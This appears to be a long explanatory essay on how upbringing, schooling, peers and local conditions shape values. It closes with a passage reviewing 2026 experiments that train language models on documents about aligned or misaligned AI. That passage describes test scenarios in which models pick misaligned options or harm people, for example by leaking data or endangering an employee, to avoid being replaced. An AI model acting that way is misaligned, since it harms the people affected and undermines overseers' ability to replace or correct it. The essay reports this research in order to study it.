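The evidence that behaviour changed is weaker. Students who had used the new book were less likely to own stocks or bonds, which fits their scepticism about markets. They weren't significantly more active in politics or more likely to have worked with students from ethnic minorities, though the youngest students had not yet been able to vote.

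It is also unclear whether the book gave students new values, because it may mostly have changed their beliefs about how China works. The word "election" appeared twice in the old book and 120 times in the new one, and students who used the new book knew more about elections for village heads and local congresses. Someone who learns that citizens can vote for some officials may trust the government more without wanting anything different from it.

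### Growing up under the Nazis

In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) studied a far more intense campaign. Nazi schools taught racial ideology in every subject, and children had to join the Hitler Youth, whose official training handbook devoted 45 of its 105 pages to race. The researchers used 1996 and 2006 surveys of about 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities. They counted respondents as committed antisemites if they strongly agreed with three statements, including that Jews have too much influence in the world.

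About 4 percent of all respondents met this definition, but about 10 percent of those born in the 1930s did. That was more than double the share among people born in the decade before or after. The difference had lasted at least half a century after the regime fell.

The survey also asked how respondents would feel about a Jewish neighbour or a Jew marrying into their family. People born in the 1930s scored an average of 0.35 points higher than everyone else on a 7-point scale across seven questions, including these two. This suggests that the campaign affected feelings as well as opinions, but the survey didn't measure how respondents treated Jews.

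The campaign worked best where antisemitism was already common. The researchers estimated that being born in the 1930s made someone about 4 percentage points more likely to be a committed antisemite in towns where antisemitic parties had won no votes before the First World War, and about 8 points more likely where those parties had won 10 percent. The existing local culture seems to have made children more receptive to what they were taught, perhaps because their parents and neighbours agreed with their teachers.

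This evidence is weaker than the evidence from China, because Nazi schooling reached the whole country at once and left no unexposed group of the same age for comparison. Voigtländer and Voth conclude that schools and youth organisations mattered most, partly on the grounds that the effect wasn't larger in places with more radios, cinema seats or Nazi party members. But people born in the 1930s also went through bombing, defeat and often the loss of a father, and those born in 1939 were only six when the war ended. It is also puzzling that men born in the 1920s, who had plenty of Nazi schooling, weren't unusually likely to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth argue that the most fanatical of them volunteered for units with very high casualties. This is plausible, and women born in the 1920s did show the effect, but it is an explanation after the fact.

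### A year with a mentor

The best evidence about behaviour toward others comes from a programme with no moral curriculum. Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2018), in *The Formation of Prosociality*, studied 590 children in Bonn and Cologne, mostly aged 7 to 9, whose parents had a low income, had little education or were single. They randomly chose 212 of them for a mentoring programme called "Balu und Du". A volunteer, usually a university student, spent an afternoon a week with the child for up to a year, cooking, visiting the zoo or talking. Children who got a mentor met with that mentor about 23 times on average.

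The researchers measured how much children gave away in games with real rewards, how much they trusted people, and how kind and helpful their mothers said they were. On a combined score, children chosen for the programme scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the control group shortly after it ended, and about 0.22 higher two years later. Only 74 percent of the chosen children got a mentor, so the effect of having one was probably larger, perhaps 0.27 ÷ 0.74 = 0.36 standard deviations.

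The children gave away significantly more in the games, but their mothers' reports of everyday behaviour showed no clear improvement. Kosse and colleagues suggest that the reports were less accurate than the games. The children's generosity may also have increased more toward strangers in a game than toward their siblings.

The programme helped most when the child's mother was not very prosocial. In a statistical analysis, about 40 percent of the effect came from contact with a very prosocial adult, and another 20 percent from very interactive activities, such as conversation and board games. The researchers didn't randomly vary these factors, so the percentages are much less certain than the overall effect. Still, these results fit the idea that children copy people they like and admire. Mentors also gave up their free afternoons without pay, which may have persuaded children that they were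 sincere.

### Ethics classes and meat

University students are older than the people in most research on moral education, and their teachers mainly use arguments. Schwitzgebel's 2013 review, *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, found only a few studies of behaviour, which together suggested that the classes had no overall effect. Philosophy professors are more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is wrong, but they report eating about as much of it.

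Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer then ran an experiment with 1,143 students in four large philosophy courses in California (*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, 2020). About half read an article against eating meat, discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a video about factory farms. The rest did the same with an article about giving to charity. Schwitzgebel expected the lesson on meat not to detectably change what students bought, while Cokelet and Singer expected that it would.

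About a week later, 43 percent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the charity group. The researchers also had campus receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the meat group and stayed at 52 percent in the charity group. The drop lasted at least several weeks.

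What students said was only loosely connected to what they did. The correlation between a student's opinion of factory-farmed meat and how often they later bought meat was −0.13, so opinion accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in purchases. Hardly anyone became a vegetarian, and most of the change seems to have come from many students buying slightly less meat. The charity lesson may have backfired, because students who had read that luxuries are unethical were less likely than the meat group to say they planned to avoid them.

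The study has some weaknesses. The researchers could assign students to groups almost at random in only some classes. They also gave students food vouchers as a second test, but few students used them, and only 10 percent of voucher users in each group chose a meatless meal. Vegetarians led all the discussions about meat, so students may have been following their example.

In a second experiment, the same researchers addressed this last problem by using some discussion leaders who ate meat (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*). Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 percent, whether or not students had watched a film about factory farms. Purchases with meat fell from 51 to 42 percent of the larger purchases, but stayed constant among students not taking the courses. However, only 113 of the students in the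 courses had usable receipts, and the pandemic stopped the researchers from checking whether the effect lasted a year.

Results from other studies differ on how long such effects last and whether behaviour changes at all. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment by Andrew Jalil and colleagues in which economics students learned about the effects of meat on the climate and their health. The share of their meals containing meat fell from about 58 to 54 percent, then slowly returned to about its earlier level by the end of the year. But a longer record, covering more than 100,000 meals over three years, shows a drop of 5.6 percentage points after a lesson on meat and the climate, with no sign of reversal. *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021) reports three randomised experiments in which a 20-minute film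 greatly changed what people intended to eat but didn't change what they ate.

None of these experiments shows whether the students came to find meat less appealing. After the first lesson, 37 percent agreed that they should feel guilty about eating factory-farmed meat, compared with 25 percent of the charity group, but someone can hold that opinion and still enjoy a burger. One class is probably not enough to produce the disgust at meat that many moral vegetarians feel.

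### Character education in schools

Many schools teach traits such as honesty, kindness and self-control directly, through lessons, stories, class meetings and service projects. In *A comprehensive meta-analysis of character education programs* (2023), Brown, McGrath and colleagues combined 214 studies with more than 300,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.24 of a standard deviation. At that size, a typical student in a programme would score higher than about 60 percent of comparable students outside it.

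That average covers very different programmes and measures. A child who has spent a term on honesty lessons can give the right answers on a questionnaire about honesty without having become more honest. Schools that volunteer for a programme may also have unusually keen teachers. A large trial in the United States avoided the second problem by randomly assigning 84 elementary schools to one of seven programmes or to their usual teaching. Its final report in 2010 found that, on average, the programmes did not improve children's behaviour or their social and emotional skills over three years. But the control schools also taught some character education, so the trial tested whether a formal programme adds to what schools already do.

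### Do reasons work better than drill?

Parents, teachers and now AI developers have to decide how much to explain the conduct they want and how much to just train it. Much of the case for explaining comes from studies of families. In 1967, Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein found that middle-class American children whose parents often used induction tended to feel more guilt and show more consideration for others, while those whose parents relied on force and threats tended to show less. The researchers found few such links in poorer families.

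These are correlations, and the influence could run from child to parent. In a 1979 experiment, Barbara Keller and Richard Bell trained nine-year-old girls to act either attentively or inattentively toward adults who were trying to get them to be considerate. The adults gave more reasons to the attentive girls and more often offered rewards to the inattentive ones. Parents probably do the same, so considerate children may hear more reasons because they are easier to reason with. Parents also pass on genes, and their parenting has little measurable effect on their children's adult personalities.

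Experiments provide some support for giving children reasons for rules. In 1983, Leon Kuczynski told nine- and ten-year-olds not to look at some attractive toys while they worked on a dull task. Children who heard how disobeying would affect someone else followed the rule better when alone than children who heard only the prohibition. But the experiment lasted only minutes, and it compared giving a reason with giving a bare command, not with months of practice.

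A 1965 experiment by Jonathan Freedman, which lasted longer, comes close to a devaluation test. Freedman told boys not to play with an exciting toy robot, threatening some with serious trouble and giving others only a mild warning. Nearly all of them left it alone. Several weeks later, a different adult let them play with whatever they liked and said nothing about the robot. Most of the boys who had been severely threatened now played with it, while most of those given the mild warning still didn't.

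Freedman proposed that a boy who obeys a mild warning can't attribute his obedience to fear, so he decides he doesn't want the robot much anyway. If so, part of the apparent advantage of reasoning with children may come from the absence of threats. Parents who explain things usually shout less, so studies of families can't easily separate the effects of explaining more from those of shouting less.

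Rewards and mild punishment can change how children behave. In randomised trials of parent-training programmes such as Incredible Years, parents learn to praise good behaviour, ignore minor misbehaviour and apply calm, predictable consequences. Their children generally become less aggressive and defiant. These programmes mostly treat children who already behave badly, and the trials rarely test what children do when no adult could find out.

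An adult's example may influence children more than either reasons or rewards. In a 1975 experiment, J. Philippe Rushton had children aged 7 to 11 watch an adult win tokens in a game. The adult either gave some to charity or kept them all, and also spoke in favour of generosity or selfishness. When the children won their own tokens, they mostly did what the adult had done, whatever the adult had recommended. The adult's example still influenced them two months later.

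Nobody seems to have randomly assigned children to years of explanation or years of practice and then checked what they wanted as adults. Which method works better may also depend on the rule. The boy who ate the cake can see that his sister is crying, so he can connect the reason he is given to his own feelings. A child who asks why the family doesn't eat pork can't see anyone who is upset, so parents may have to rely more on practice, example and their own authority.

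## How much culture can change: twins, migrants and local conditions

Children whose parents refuse pork usually grow up to refuse it too. The Institute for Family Studies' *When It Comes to Religion and Politics, Parents Are More Influential* describes a review by Alan Cooperman of the Pew Research Center, which found that most parents pass on both their religious and their political affiliation. But parents also pass on their genes, so we can't tell from the resemblance how much the children learned at home. Researchers try to separate the effects of genes and upbringing by studying twins and adopted children.

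### The twin method

Identical twins have almost exactly the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in one home. If identical twins are more alike in some trait than fraternal twins are, genes are probably the reason. The standard model splits the variation in a trait into three parts that add up to 1:

- A: differences in genes.
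- C: anything other than genes that makes children in the same family alike, including their home, school and neighbourhood.
- E: everything else, such as luck, separate friends and errors in measurement.

Identical twins share A and C. Fraternal twins share C but only half of A. If rMZ is the correlation between identical twins and rDZ the correlation between fraternal twins, then:

rMZ = A + C

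rDZ = A/2 + C

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves A/2, which gives the usual formulas:

A = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

C = 2rDZ − rMZ

Suppose the correlations for some trait are 0.50 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins. Then A is 2 × 0.25 = 0.50 and C is 0.50 − 0.50 = 0, so growing up in the same family has no detectable effect. If the correlations are 0.60 and 0.50 instead, A is 2 × 0.10 = 0.20 and C is 1.00 − 0.60 = 0.40.

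These formulas assume, among other things, that parents don't treat identical twins more alike just because they are identical. In *Heritability*, Byrnes quotes the psychologist Eric Turkheimer on studies of twins whose parents were wrong about whether the twins were identical. The results generally support the assumption, though Turkheimer advises against relying on the second decimal place of the estimates.

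Two other assumptions matter more for values. Husbands and wives often resemble each other in politics and religion, so fraternal twins may share more than half of the relevant genes. If they share 60 percent, a trait with a true A of 0.60 and a true C of 0 would produce correlations of 0.60 and 0.36, and the formula would give a C of 0.12. Genes that have an effect only in combination cause the opposite error. Fraternal twins rarely inherit the same combinations, so their correlation is lower, which can push the estimate of C below zero.

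Adoption studies avoid the second problem. Adoptive siblings share a home but are no more related than strangers, so any similarity between them is a direct estimate of C, unless the adoption agency placed similar children in the same family.

### Personality, religion and politics

For adult personality, Byrnes puts C at about zero. Knowing whether adoptive parents divorced or had trouble controlling their anger hardly helps predict whether their adopted child will become an anxious adult. This finding covers the ordinary range of homes in rich countries, but not severe neglect or poverty, which few families in these studies experience.

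Religious and political affiliations are different. Byrnes cites a 1990 study by Lindon Eaves and colleagues that found a strong family effect on which religion people belong to, and a 2012 paper by Peter Hatemi and Rose McDermott that found a family effect on which party they support. Hatemi and McDermott found no such effect on whether people were liberal or conservative overall. Byrnes suggests that people pick a religion or party in childhood and rarely change it, but that each includes many kinds of people, and genes influence where someone ends up within it.

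Willoughby and colleagues (2021), in *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes*, tested whether parents' influence outlasts adolescence. In 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30, they found that both parents passed on most of the seven measured attitudes, partly through genes and partly not. Genes had their largest effects on religiousness and social liberalism, according to Marginal Revolution's summary, *Your political views are not your own* (2021). The environment parents provided had its largest effects on political orientation and egalitarianism.

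The result for political orientation doesn't fit well with Hatemi and McDermott's. Genes that work in combination might have hidden a family effect in the twin data, or the two teams may have measured different things. The results for religion are easier to reconcile, because genes seem to have more influence on how religious people are, and upbringing more on which religion they have. This is roughly what we would expect if culture supplies the target of a drive and genes affect its strength, although nobody has shown that religiousness depends on any particular innate drive.

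Voting shows both influences too. *Prebirth Factors, Postbirth Factors, and Voting* reports that Swedish adoptees were more likely to vote if their biological parents voted, and also if their adoptive parents did. The adoptive home made more difference to adoptees whose biological mothers didn't vote.

Children also help determine what they take from their parents. According to *The Role of Child Perception and Motivation in Political Socialization* (2021), children who are close to their parents are more likely to want to be like them, but no better at knowing what their parents believe. The paper also reports that children in more political homes recognise their parents' values more accurately but are no keener to adopt them. Grusec and Goodnow's account of discipline also distinguishes understanding from acceptance.

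### Why twins say little about differences between cultures

Twin and adoption studies explain differences between people within one population, usually a single country, so they don't detect an influence that reaches everyone in that population. China's new textbook, for example, could shift the opinions of a whole school year without making twins any more alike relative to their classmates.

Suppose people in one country rate the importance of obedience at 3 out of 10 on average, and people in another rate it at 7. Within each country, the scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the correlations are 0.50 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins. A researcher studying only one of the countries would find a shared-environment effect (C) of zero and might conclude that upbringing has no effect on how people feel about obedience.

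If the same researcher pooled equal numbers of twins from both countries, the correlations would rise to 0.90 and 0.85, because both twins in a pair always come from the same country. C would then be 1.70 − 0.90 = 0.80, even though nothing about the twins or their parents has changed. The pooled figure doesn't prove that culture is responsible, since it includes anything that makes the two countries differ.

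A high value of A can also depend on culture. Turkheimer retells a thought experiment by the sociologist Christopher Jencks about a society that despises children with red hair, so families neglect them and schools discriminate against them. If these children grew up with low IQ scores, a twin study would correctly show that genes made a difference. But those genes would affect IQ only because of how people treated redheads, and their effect would disappear if people stopped mistreating them.

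### Parents or peers?

If parents have so little effect on adult personality, children must get their culture somewhere else. The psychologist Judith Rich Harris argued in *The Nurture Assumption* (1998) that they get it mainly from other children. She thought children learn at home how to behave there, and from their peer group how to behave everywhere else. Accent is the clearest example, because immigrants' children usually speak like their playmates rather than their parents.

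Byrnes largely agrees, because children take on the norms of people they admire, and those are often not their parents. Toddlers admire their parents somewhat, but they admire slightly older children at least as much. Admiration for parents usually weakens through childhood and often turns negative at puberty. Byrnes objects to saying that adults "socialize" children, because the child's own brain determines whom to admire and what to copy. He cites abrupt changes in custom as evidence. Most American women stopped breastfeeding within a single generation in the mid-20th century, which would be odd if daughters mainly absorbed their mothers' habits.

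But a low C doesn't show that peers cause the remaining differences. Byrnes himself cites a 2000 review in which Turkheimer and Mary Waldron found that measured differences between siblings' environments, including their peer relationships, had no clear effect on how the siblings turned out. And children in one family usually live in one neighbourhood, so if local peers had a large effect on personality, some of it should appear in C. The case for peer influence is much stronger for accents and customs than for temperament.

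Parents can still matter in ways that such studies easily miss. Byrnes gives the example that someone who grew up in Churubusco, a tiny town in Indiana, is far more likely than other Americans to live there as an adult, because they know the town exists and what living there is like. Parents can similarly introduce a child to an unusual hobby or career, and the child then decides whether to keep it. Parents also choose the neighbourhood where the child makes many of their friends.

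### Migrants' children

Migrants' children are a useful test because their parents come from one culture and many of their peers belong to another. They also help show whether women in two countries work at different rates because they want different things or because wages, laws and childcare differ. Daughters of migrants from both countries who live in the same place face the same wages, laws and childcare, so these can't explain differences between them.

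Fernández and Fogli (2009), in *Culture*, applied this idea to American women whose parents were immigrants. They looked up how many women had worked in each woman's family's country of origin in the past, and how many children women there had typically had. Those figures reflect the country's economy as well as its beliefs about women's roles, but only the beliefs should still matter to a woman living in the United States. Both figures helped to predict how much the American women worked and how many children they had, even after Fernández and Fogli accounted for education and the husbands' characteristics.

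Fernández calls this the epidemiological approach in *Women, Work, and Culture*. She found that the attitudes people expressed in the country of ancestry, as well as their behaviour, predicted how much the women worked.

Paola Giuliano (2007) used the same method to study when young adults leave home. Young people in southern Europe live with their parents much longer than those in northern Europe, and economists had blamed this on expensive housing and a lack of jobs. Giuliano found a similar pattern among the American-born children of immigrants from those countries, who all faced American housing and job markets.

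These studies support the claim that families and communities pass on preferences that outlast the conditions they came from. But the method leaves several other explanations open:

- Migrants aren't typical of the country they leave. A couple who emigrate may be unusually ambitious, or may be leaving because they dislike its customs.
- Their children inherit genes from the same country. Women's employment and family size have changed within a few generations in many countries, far too fast for genes to be the cause, but genes could still contribute to differences between groups at one time.
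- Groups differ in wealth, in education and in how other Americans treat them. Fernández and Fogli controlled for some of this, and judged that neither unmeasured skills nor ethnic networks were likely to explain their results.

We also can't tell from these studies whether the daughters came to want what their grandmothers had. A woman may have a third child because she always pictured a large family, or because her mother kept asking.

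The results don't fit the strongest version of Harris's theory, in which children don't carry their parents' ways outside the home, but they don't refute it either. Fernández and Fogli reported in a 2005 working paper that ancestry had more influence where members of an ethnic group tended to live in the same neighbourhoods. A girl in such a neighbourhood has friends, aunts and shopkeepers who share her parents' expectations, so her peers and her parents may be teaching her the same thing.

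### Differences that nobody taught

Some differences between groups may arise without teaching. The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides argued in 1992 that the same evolved mind can respond differently to different surroundings, and called the result evoked culture. They compared people to identical jukeboxes that select a song based on their location and the time. All the jukeboxes in one city would play the same song, and those in another city would play a different one, without any copying between them.

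One of their examples is food sharing among the Aché, who were foragers in Paraguay. The Aché shared meat throughout the band but shared gathered food much less widely. Even a good hunter often comes home with nothing, so sharing meat protects everyone against bad luck. Success at gathering depends more on effort, so someone who shares everything may end up feeding the lazy. If people have an innate readiness to share whatever depends on luck, they might arrive at these rules wherever food is similar. But Aché children saw adults share meat after every successful hunt, so they could also have learned the rule.

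In practice, local conditions and transmission are hard to separate. Nettle and Heintz, in *Studying culture from an evolutionary psychological perspective*, describe Tooby and Cosmides's model as a cycle. A person's mind assesses the local situation and produces behaviour to suit it, and that behaviour becomes part of the situation others respond to. Nettle and Heintz also give the example of chairs, which are lower in Japan than in Europe. People in Japan sit closer to the ground because of the chairs, not because they copied other sitters, but the chairs are low because furniture makers kept making them that way.

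Migration can help tell the two apart. If a difference is purely evoked, it should disappear soon after people move, and their children should behave like everyone else in the new country. The studies of women's work and of leaving home found that some differences last longer. These differences may still have begun as responses to local conditions. Fasching and Lelkes argue that local ecology and the need to cooperate shaped family structure in preindustrial societies, and that families then passed on the values that went with it. In surveys of second-generation immigrants from about 180 ethnic groups in 32 European countries, they found that respondents' political attitudes were related to their ancestors' family structure.

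### Why hot countries have spicy food

Spices are a well-known test of whether local conditions explain cultural differences. *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Psychology Offers a Rapprochement to Cultural Psychology* lists spicy cuisines, food taboos and eating dirt among the traditions that might be responses to germs. The idea is that meat spoils faster in hot places and many spices kill bacteria, so people who enjoyed spicy food would have been ill less often, whether or not they knew why.

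Billing and Sherman (1998) tested this in *Antimicrobial Functions of Spices* with 4,578 meat recipes from traditional cookbooks in 36 countries. In ten countries, including India and Thailand, every recipe used at least one spice, compared with about two thirds of recipes in Norway. A country's average temperature had a correlation of 0.74 with the share of its recipes that used spices and 0.57 with the number of spices per recipe.

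Three further results support the explanation. All 30 spices with suitable laboratory data slowed or killed some bacteria, and garlic, onion, allspice and oregano worked against every species researchers tested them on. Hotter countries made more use of the strongest spices but not clearly of the weaker ones. Hotter countries also didn't have more kinds of spice plant growing in them, so people there weren't just using whatever was available.

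Billing and Sherman also considered whether spices hide the taste of bad meat, and pointed out that this would be dangerous, since anyone who can't taste that meat has gone off is more likely to eat it. They rejected the idea that spices cool people by making them sweat, because most spices popular in hot countries don't have that effect.

The laboratory tests didn't always match conditions in food. In one study, rosemary stopped a common bacterium in a culture medium, but stopping it in meat took more than ten times as much. The pattern within countries was mixed. Recipes from China's warmer southwest used more spices on average than those from the northeast (3.2 against 2.3), but recipes from the northern United States used slightly more than southern ones.

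The most serious difficulty was that countries aren't independent of one another. Norway, Sweden and Denmark have similar food partly because they share a history, and all three are cold. If we count them as separate cases of cold places with mild food, we count one case three times. Francis Galton raised this objection to comparisons between cultures in the 19th century. Billing and Sherman knew about it, but when they tried keeping only unrelated countries, too few were left to analyse, so they kept all 36.

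Bromham, Skeels and colleagues (2021), in *There is little evidence that spicy food in hot countries*, returned to the question with 33,750 recipes from 70 cuisines, using methods that biologists developed for comparing related species. Hotter places did have spicier food, but temperature didn't help predict how spicy a cuisine was once they accounted for how near and how closely related the cuisines were to each other. In Bromham and Yaxley (2023), *Neighbours and relatives*, distance and relatedness account for over half of the variation in spice use.

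Spice use was still related to foodborne illness after these corrections. But Bromham explains in *Why do hot countries have spicy food?* that it was also related to deaths in car accidents, which spices don't plausibly cause. Poorer countries tend to have spicier food, worse health and more dangerous roads. National income predicted spiciness better than temperature or infection did.

Bromham and colleagues also tested two other predictions of the germ explanation and found support for neither. People don't use more vinegar and alcohol, which kill germs, where infections are common. Meat dishes contain more spices than other dishes, but they contain more ingredients of every kind, and their spiciness isn't related to how often food makes people ill locally.

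This is a good reason to stop citing the temperature correlation as evidence, but it doesn't prove the germ explanation wrong. Bromham and Yaxley accept an objection from Edward Hagen and colleagues that the number of spices in a dish may be a poor measure, because a lot of chili might kill more germs than a pinch each of six other spices. The correction may also remove too much, since neighbouring countries could have similar food partly because they have similar weather, and the method doesn't count that as an effect of temperature. National income today also can't have caused people to put pepper in stews several centuries ago.

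Other explanations based on health haven't done better. *No evidence that spice consumption is a cancer prevention mechanism* compared 36 countries and found that rates of almost all digestive system cancers were unrelated to how much spice people ate. Bromham and Yaxley also cite Wormley and Cohen, who found no correlation between food taboos and the prevalence of germs. This counts against the popular idea that people ban foods such as pork mainly to avoid disease.

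Even if a hot climate was the original reason for a spicy cuisine, it wouldn't explain how a particular child comes to enjoy the burn of chili. The dogs in the Mexican village that Rozin and Schiller studied lived in the same climate as the children and never came to prefer chili.

### Drives also shape culture

Culture acts on people's drives, but the French anthropologist Dan Sperber drew attention to how people's minds also shape culture. People seldom copy a story or a rule exactly. They forget parts and fill the gaps with whatever seems natural to them, and since human minds are similar, they tend to make similar changes. Sperber called this cultural attraction.

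In one of Sperber's examples, a careless storyteller has the hunters rescue Little Red Riding Hood from the wolf's belly but forgets her grandmother. Many listeners will put the grandmother back when they retell the story, because it feels incomplete without her, so the original version can survive even if nobody has a good memory.

Nettle and Heintz make a similar point about traditions in general. Each person may change a tradition only slightly, but as traditions are passed on many times, languages become easier to learn, tunes easier to sing and moral systems easier to accept. Small differences in how reliably traditions are passed on add up quickly. If parents pass on a rule against spitting at the table 95 percent of the time, and a rule about which hand should hold the knife 90 percent of the time, then after 20 generations about 36 percent of families would still have the first rule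 and only 12 percent the second (assuming nobody relearns a rule from neighbours).

The philosopher Shaun Nichols (2002) took rules from a guide to manners for boys that Erasmus published in 1530 and checked which of them people still follow. Rules against disgusting acts were more likely to have survived than other rules. Disgust may not be the whole reason, because some of these rules also stop people from spreading disease. But urban legends don't prevent disease, and in experiments by Chip Heath, Chris Bell and Emily Sternberg (2001), people were more willing to pass on a legend when it was more disgusting.

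Cultural attraction may explain why taboos on meat are much more common than taboos on vegetables. People easily learn to be disgusted by meat, just as monkeys easily learn to fear snakes, so a ban on some kind of meat is likely to produce real revulsion in children. As adults, those children will find the ban obvious and pass it on with conviction. A community could presumably ban a vegetable too, but parents would have to keep reminding people of the rule.

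A rule gives disgust a target, and the disgust then helps the rule to last. A person's aversion to pork needs both culture and an innate drive, which makes it harder to say how much of it comes from each.

Attraction explains what cultures have in common better than it explains how they differ. If all minds were equally drawn to the same version of every custom, customs would end up the same everywhere. Nettle and Heintz allow that in some cases psychology favours no particular version, so many traditions could last equally well, and history or local circumstances determine which one a society has. Disgust makes a society likely to reject some kind of meat, but explaining why it rejects pork rather than beef requires looking at its past.

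## Experiments that shape an AI model's values with training documents

AI researchers can train copies of a language model on different documents, treat the copies identically afterwards and compare how they behave. Nobody can run a similar experiment on a society, because that would mean rerunning its past with one custom changed. In 2026 several teams used such experiments on language models to test whether documents about good conduct change what a model does or only what it can recite.

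### How developers train a language model

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts it to make the actual next token more probable. A pretrained model can continue almost any kind of text, but it doesn't yet behave like an assistant.

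Developers then use fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, usually conversations in which an assistant responds the way the developers want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In a coding task, for example, the model's program might score 1 if it passes a set of tests and 0 if it doesn't.

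A model spec, or constitution, is a document in which a developer describes the behaviour and values its model should have. OpenAI has a Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for Claude. Developers can teach a model its spec through examples of the right behaviour, or by training it on documents that discuss the spec. They often add these documents between pretraining and fine-tuning, in a stage called midtraining. Other AI models usually write the documents, in the style of news articles, research papers, blog posts or stories.

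Most of these experiments measure misalignment, which means behaviour that goes against what the developers intend, such as deceiving users or sabotaging oversight.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

Web text contains a lot of science fiction and commentary about dangerous AI, and a model might learn from it that this is how AI systems behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by comparing four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1 percent of extra documents. One model's extra documents described AI systems choosing a misaligned action, and the other's described them choosing a good one.

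The models then answered thousands of two-option questions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. The extra documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions, but the researchers wrote no documents for the second set.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
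|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The effect weakened but persisted after fine-tuning and further training on preferred answers. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned option 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text.

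Documents about well-behaved AI also worked when the researchers added them only in the last 1 percent of pretraining. After fine-tuning, this model scored 15 percent, compared with 13 percent for a model that had seen about ten times as many such documents throughout pretraining. Developers can therefore test a set of documents on an existing model without repeating its pretraining. Training on the documents slightly reduced general ability, lowering average scores on seven tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

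The test closely resembled the training, though. For each question in the first set, the researchers had generated an average of about 2,800 documents describing an AI that made the right choice in a similar situation. One commenter on the forum LessWrong guessed that much of the effect in *Alignment Pretraining* came from this similarity. The second set of questions had no matching documents, which partly answers the objection, but it had the same two-option format and similar themes. Choosing an option in a quiz is also much easier than behaving well during a long task.

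OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, supports the commenter's suspicion. OpenAI trained a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini, on 230,000 of the same documents. It then trained the model to reason, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers in mathematics, coding and similar subjects. The documents still had the expected effect on the two-option questions, but it was smaller. In more realistic conversations, documents about good AI and documents about bad AI usually led to similar scores. In tests where the model carried out tasks as an agent, neither kind made a clear difference on average.

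In some tests, documents about misaligned AI led to better behaviour than documents about well-behaved AI. Tice and colleagues similarly found that, after fine-tuning, a model trained with extra documents about misaligned AI behaved better than one trained with ordinary web text. So models don't simply copy the AI systems described in their training text. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may make questions of right and wrong conduct more prominent in a model, which could help later training improve its behaviour.

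*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a LessWrong post, speculates that more capable models might recognise these documents as fabricated and develop a personality that distrusts the people who tried to manipulate them. Commenters replied that there is no evidence for this, and that developers could tell a model what the documents are for. The author agreed that this would take little effort and be worth doing. Nobody seems to have tested whether the documents would work as well if models were told their purpose.

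### The cheese experiment

Fine-tuning examples often fit more than one value, just as people can refuse pork for different reasons. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether training documents can determine which value a model learns from such examples.

The researchers began with conversations in which an assistant states preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordable things, because they like American things, or just because of the taste. The researchers wrote a model spec for each of the first two explanations and generated documents from each spec. They trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, on the affordability documents and another on the documents about America. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on the cheese conversations.

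The researchers tested the models on subjects unrelated to cheese. The first model tended to prefer affordable options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed these tendencies less strongly, so the documents and the fine-tuning both seemed to contribute.

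Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and found a weaker pattern. They pointed out that documents praising America could make a model more pro-American without any help from cheese. To show that documents change what a model learns from the cheese conversations, the combination has to do more than the two parts do separately:

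Extra effect = (both) − (cheese only) − (documents only) + (neither)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model takes the pro-American position 40 percent of the time with neither kind of training, 45 percent with cheese training only, 55 percent with documents only and 70 percent with both. Cheese training alone adds 5 points and documents alone add 15, so we would expect 60 percent with both if the two effects simply added up. The extra effect of combining them is 70 − 60 = 10 points.

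Across six models and two values, Baines and colleagues found a clear extra effect in six of the twelve cases and a marginal one in another. The results also varied a lot between values. The model with the largest effect for affordability, about 20 points, showed no clear effect for America, while the Llama model showed an effect of 16 points for America and none for affordability. The researchers had to reconstruct some of the original data and code, and they trained each version only once. Still, it seems that documents can sometimes steer what a model learns from ambiguous examples, but not reliably in models of this size.

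### Blackmail and other harmful acts

Li and colleagues also tested a situation closer to what developers worry about, in which a model managing a company's email discovers that the company may replace it. The model can either accept being replaced or do something harmful to prevent it, such as leaking confidential information or endangering an employee.

The researchers wrote a spec about self-preservation that explains how a fear of being shut down can distort judgment and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two models on documents about this spec, then fine-tuned them on short conversations that showed the right attitude. These conversations had no email tools or threats of replacement, so the test was very different from the training. For comparison, they used a method based on deliberative alignment, which skips the documents and fine-tunes the model on similar conversations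 that include step-by-step reasoning about the spec.

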